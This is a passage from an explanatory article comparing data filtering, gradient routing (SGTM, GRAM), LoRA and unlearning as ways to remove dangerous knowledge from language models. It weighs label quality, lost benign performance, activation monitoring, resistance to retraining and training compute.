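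Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps the module could also monitor how strongly it activates, to detect when the model is using the dangerous capability. This would lose no benign knowledge, since nothing is switched off. But a module trained on many wrongly flagged leaflets would probably also activate on harmless questions about vaccines, so poor labels would cause false alarms instead of lost knowledge.

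### The case for simply filtering

Nardo argues that routing is better than filtering because it copes with imperfect labels and lets developers give different users different access and monitor the use of dangerous knowledge. Sanderson replied online that developers of leading models care a great deal about performance, and that routing loses more benign performance as it removes more of the target domain. Sanderson also doubts that routed models resist retraining as well as models trained on filtered text, and thinks routing's main advantage is that it is feasible more often because it needs fewer labels.

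The objection about performance is strongest against SGTM, which did worse than filtering did on general knowledge and much worse on medicine and related subjects. It is weaker against GRAM, which came within a few points of filtering in every comparison. But GRAM's best results depend on correct labels, and when labels are correct, filtering also removes the target domain well, so routing loses its main advantage.

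Later experiments have partly answered the doubt about retraining. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they matched an ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps for SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter, and 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. SGTM was about as hard to retrain as the filtered models, even though its labels came from an imperfect classifier.

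The choice of method also depends on how many versions of the model the developer needs. For a single public model, filtering needs one training run and has no fixed routing penalty. For the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared, filtering needed five times as much training compute as GRAM, and a benign loss of a few percent looks small by comparison. LoRA fine-tuning used about as much compute as GRAM, and its base model never trains alongside a removable part that could absorb benign learning from unflagged text. But with half of the labels missing, LoRA removed the sensitive subjects no better than filtering did.
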